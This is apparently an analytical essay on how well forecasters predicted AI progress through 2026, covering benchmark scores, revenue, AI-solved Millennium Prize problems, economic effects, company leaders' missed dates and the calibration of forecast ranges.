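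Forecasters expected companies to train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and they expected scores to approach the maximum quickly. Epoch AI has run many models on the benchmark, and together they have solved 87% of the problems. To score 88%, a single model would therefore have had to solve about as many problems as all of them combined.

Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some ignored the existing trend and partly because others expected companies to hide high scores that might attract scrutiny. They also underestimated scores on OSWorld. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

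The revenue forecast was the least accurate of the important ones. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was months out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Even people who expected machines to surpass humans within about five years underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

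Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The medians had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

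People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people who expect similar benchmark scores next year can still disagree about what those scores show. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, trusts benchmark scores less than Eli Lifland does as a guide to general ability.

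Some of the most bullish forecasters did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. It names only staff who chose to be identified. Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved and how to score them, kept his rank anonymous.

### Panel forecasts for 2026

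In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups, including the ones he made as a LEAP panelist, with events over 18 months. The table combines his figures with the panel's published medians:

| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. For 2030, experts: 75%; public: 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
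| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's averages | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

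The forecasters' clearest failure was on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of the panel's experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed 90% in 2026. Todd's forecast was more bullish than most of the panel's but still far too low.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles in each period, it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, but someone who expects it to gain two points each period would predict only 10% at the end. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

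The evidence on AI use at work is weaker than the forecast of 4% and the result of 5.7% suggest. LEAP had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of working hours in late 2024, so they were predicting that the share would double within about a year. The study behind the 2% figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the share actually grew by about 40%. Panelists underestimated the level of use because their starting figure was too low, but they may have overestimated its growth.

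Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI advances that occurred. But superforecasters did not give lower forecasts than experts on every question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% time horizon in spring 2026, the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts'.

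### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey, although she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They included five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) carried her provisional scores:

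| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not achieved |
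| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | A ten-hour text game of high quality | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her counts do not show this by themselves. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of falling within the forecast period and is equally likely to fall at any moment until it does. Mid-August was about 60% of the way through the period, so the chance that it has fallen by then is

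1 − 0.2^0.6 = 62%.

One would expect about three successes from five of these easier tasks. The same calculation gives each harder task a 13% chance, or 0.6 expected successes out of five. Cotra found that AI had achieved three of the easy tasks, counting one it had probably achieved, and at most one of the hard ones. Her probabilities were therefore about right by August, even though AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics.

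The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Cotra delegated much of the work to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed on whether AI had organised a birthday party. Fable's answer was that it probably had, without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer differed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. She also points out that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

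The best evidence for a sceptic is that no AI appears to have planned a wedding unaided. Companies would profit from an AI that could, and Cotra is confident that she would have heard of the first case. She thinks AI still lacks the reliability and judgement to manage a real project of that size.

### Forecasts for the hardest problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Todd reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. That was about 30 years away, slightly longer than the 27 years respondents gave in 2023.

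The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

A few people expected it much sooner. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts. Gary Marcus called a mathematics forecast by Schmidt "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau, another forecaster in the collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which proved too early.

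On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that a smooth flow can develop in finite time a singularity (a point where the equations stop giving a finite answer). OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

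A week earlier, even OpenAI's researchers had not expected their new model to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems, the company set the model to work on all six that remained. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours in all.

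OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The official problem has four versions, and the two that OpenAI says it settled allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* still takes this decision as a sign that the company doubts whether the proof meets the formal criteria, because the proof includes such a force. None of the forecasts depended on anyone collecting the prize.

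The second result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

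The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false one.

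The forecasts used different wording, which affects how to score them. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search himself and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That clearly counts as substantial assistance, which satisfies LEAP's question, but less clearly as AI solving the problem. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the stricter wording better, although the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI produced it together.

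The LEAP experts may have done only slightly better than the researchers, even though they thought the event likely by 2040 and it has happened. If each group considered the event equally likely in every year until it happened, the researchers gave it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026 and the median LEAP expert about 6%. Even an expert who said 81% by 2040 would have given it only about 11%. Todd's 7% covers an additional 15 months, so his chance for September 2026 was below that.

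The event badly surprised all these forecasters, and by almost the same amount. This is strong evidence against the view of AI progress behind their forecasts, because someone who expected AI to master research mathematics within two years would have given the event ten times the probability they did. However, a single miss does not prove that their probabilities were unreasonable.

### Where slow expectations have held

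Sceptics mostly make forecasts about the economy, where they have done much better. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years and GDP by roughly 1 to 1.6%. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably affect within a decade, 4.6%, by the average saving on those tasks, 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

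GDP figures so far are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, but an effect of 0.1 or 0.2% a year is far too small to detect in national statistics, which vary more than that from year to year for other reasons. The data would look much the same if the true effect were several times larger. His assumption about AI use is easier to question, because AI already assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. That comparison is rough, since a worker can use AI without saving close to 14%.

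In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that transformative economic effects will take decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Todd confirms that AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment by October 2026. The research that Murphy and colleagues reviewed in 2025 also found small overall effects on employment, although entry-level hiring had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

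Building AI has affected GDP more than using it has. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who attributes roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. That growth came from spending on computers and software, so it is not evidence that AI has made other industries more productive.

The fast growth of AI revenue is compatible with a small effect on GDP. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of the US economy, and the companies earn part of it abroad. Even if their customers gained several times what they pay, the total gain would still be modest. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support this, except for revenue.

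The economy has been ordinary in 2026, but this does little to settle the dispute between bullish and sceptical forecasters, because many of the bullish ones predicted it too. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Cotra thought that nothing too extreme would probably happen in 2026, and gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research by the end of the year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Matthew Barnett expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but doubts that US growth will exceed 15% in any year before 2030.

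Marcus has a mixed record. He correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, but he was wrong about mathematics. His forecast that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product" fits the current market for humanoids, most of which go to research and publicity.

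Some sceptics have moved towards the bullish view. The forecasters at FutureSearch had predicted a later date for superhuman coders because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. A year later they wrote that many of the specific predictions in *AI 2027*, which they had found far-fetched, seemed "scarily close" to reality. That judgement concerns the scenario's early chapters and does not show that their reasons for expecting a delay were wrong.

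### Company leaders' missed dates

The most confident early dates came from people who run AI companies. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges that prediction mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably interpreted this as a claim about Anthropic alone and still doubted it was true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss.

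Anthropic's official forecast can soon be checked. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI's results in mathematics satisfy part of the definition, but Anthropic also listed biology, engineering and computer science.

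Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He suggests that anyone who had read their six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is generous because it allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as stated. By the same rule, Musk's 2024 claim would not be overdue until 2027.

Todd also reaches the opposite conclusion to the two collections of public statements. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI, and only one of the five settled predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger came true. Both collections consist of striking predictions by prominent people, and someone who expects an unremarkable year rarely attracts attention. Panels such as LEAP also include the cautious majority. Public figures may therefore have predicted too much progress in the same years in which the typical forecaster predicted too little.

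### Late medians and narrow ranges

Calibration depends on the ranges around a forecast's median, whereas bias depends on the median itself. Todd reports that three of five outcomes fell inside his ranges and two fell outside, both because AI progressed faster than he expected. If he used LEAP's 25% and 75% values as his limits, about half of the outcomes should fall between them, which is close to his result. If he meant 80% ranges, four should fall inside, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. He was probably biased towards slow progress, but his results don't show that his ranges were too narrow. The score is also provisional, because two of the three successes, on revenue and the time horizon, concern the end of 2026.

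Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, found clearer evidence of overconfidence. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Carlini (2025) showed that at most half of the ranges for this question would contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. Most people gave narrow ranges in different places, even though they could have answered "0 to 100%".

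This test can be applied before the outcome is known. If people's 90% ranges were well calibrated, about 90% of them should contain the result on average, but here no possible result would fall within more than 50% of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence across his questions.

Overconfidence affected bulls and sceptics alike. Some of Carlini's readers gave ranges for the programming contest that ended below 50%, although AI could probably already beat half of the contestants when the readers answered. On unemployment, many gave ranges that excluded 4%, roughly the current US rate, so they were at least 90% sure of a substantial change. These readers volunteered and may not resemble professional forecasters. Still, Carlini's result shows that a person can hold a moderate view and be badly overconfident about it.

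### How much these records prove

A long list of forecasts that were too low looks like overwhelming evidence of bias, but most of them depend on how fast language models improve, so they are not separate tests. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.9. Todd's 18 months may amount to a single surprise, that the faster pace of 2024 continued, which affected almost every question at once.

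The direction of the surprise has also changed over time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who lowered their forecasts to correct for this would have done even worse in 2025 and 2026.

Scoring forecasts before their target date makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did. If people expected AI to reach some level by December and it gets there in July, a scorer can record the underestimate immediately, but if AI is behind in July, it may still catch up, so the scorer has to wait. Cotra scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in August of that year and Todd did so in October, so their lists include cases where AI reached the forecast level early but few where it fell short.

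Most scorers also have a stake in the result. Todd had published a case for AGI by 2030 and concludes that he was too cautious. Cotra graded her own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of a survey in which its staff had competed. All of them recorded errors that count against them, such as Todd's 7% for mathematics, so deliberate distortion is unlikely. But they still chose which questions to discuss and how to settle unclear cases. LEAP avoids much of this problem by fixing its questions in advance and putting them to people with opposing views, but many of those questions will not resolve until 2030 or 2040.
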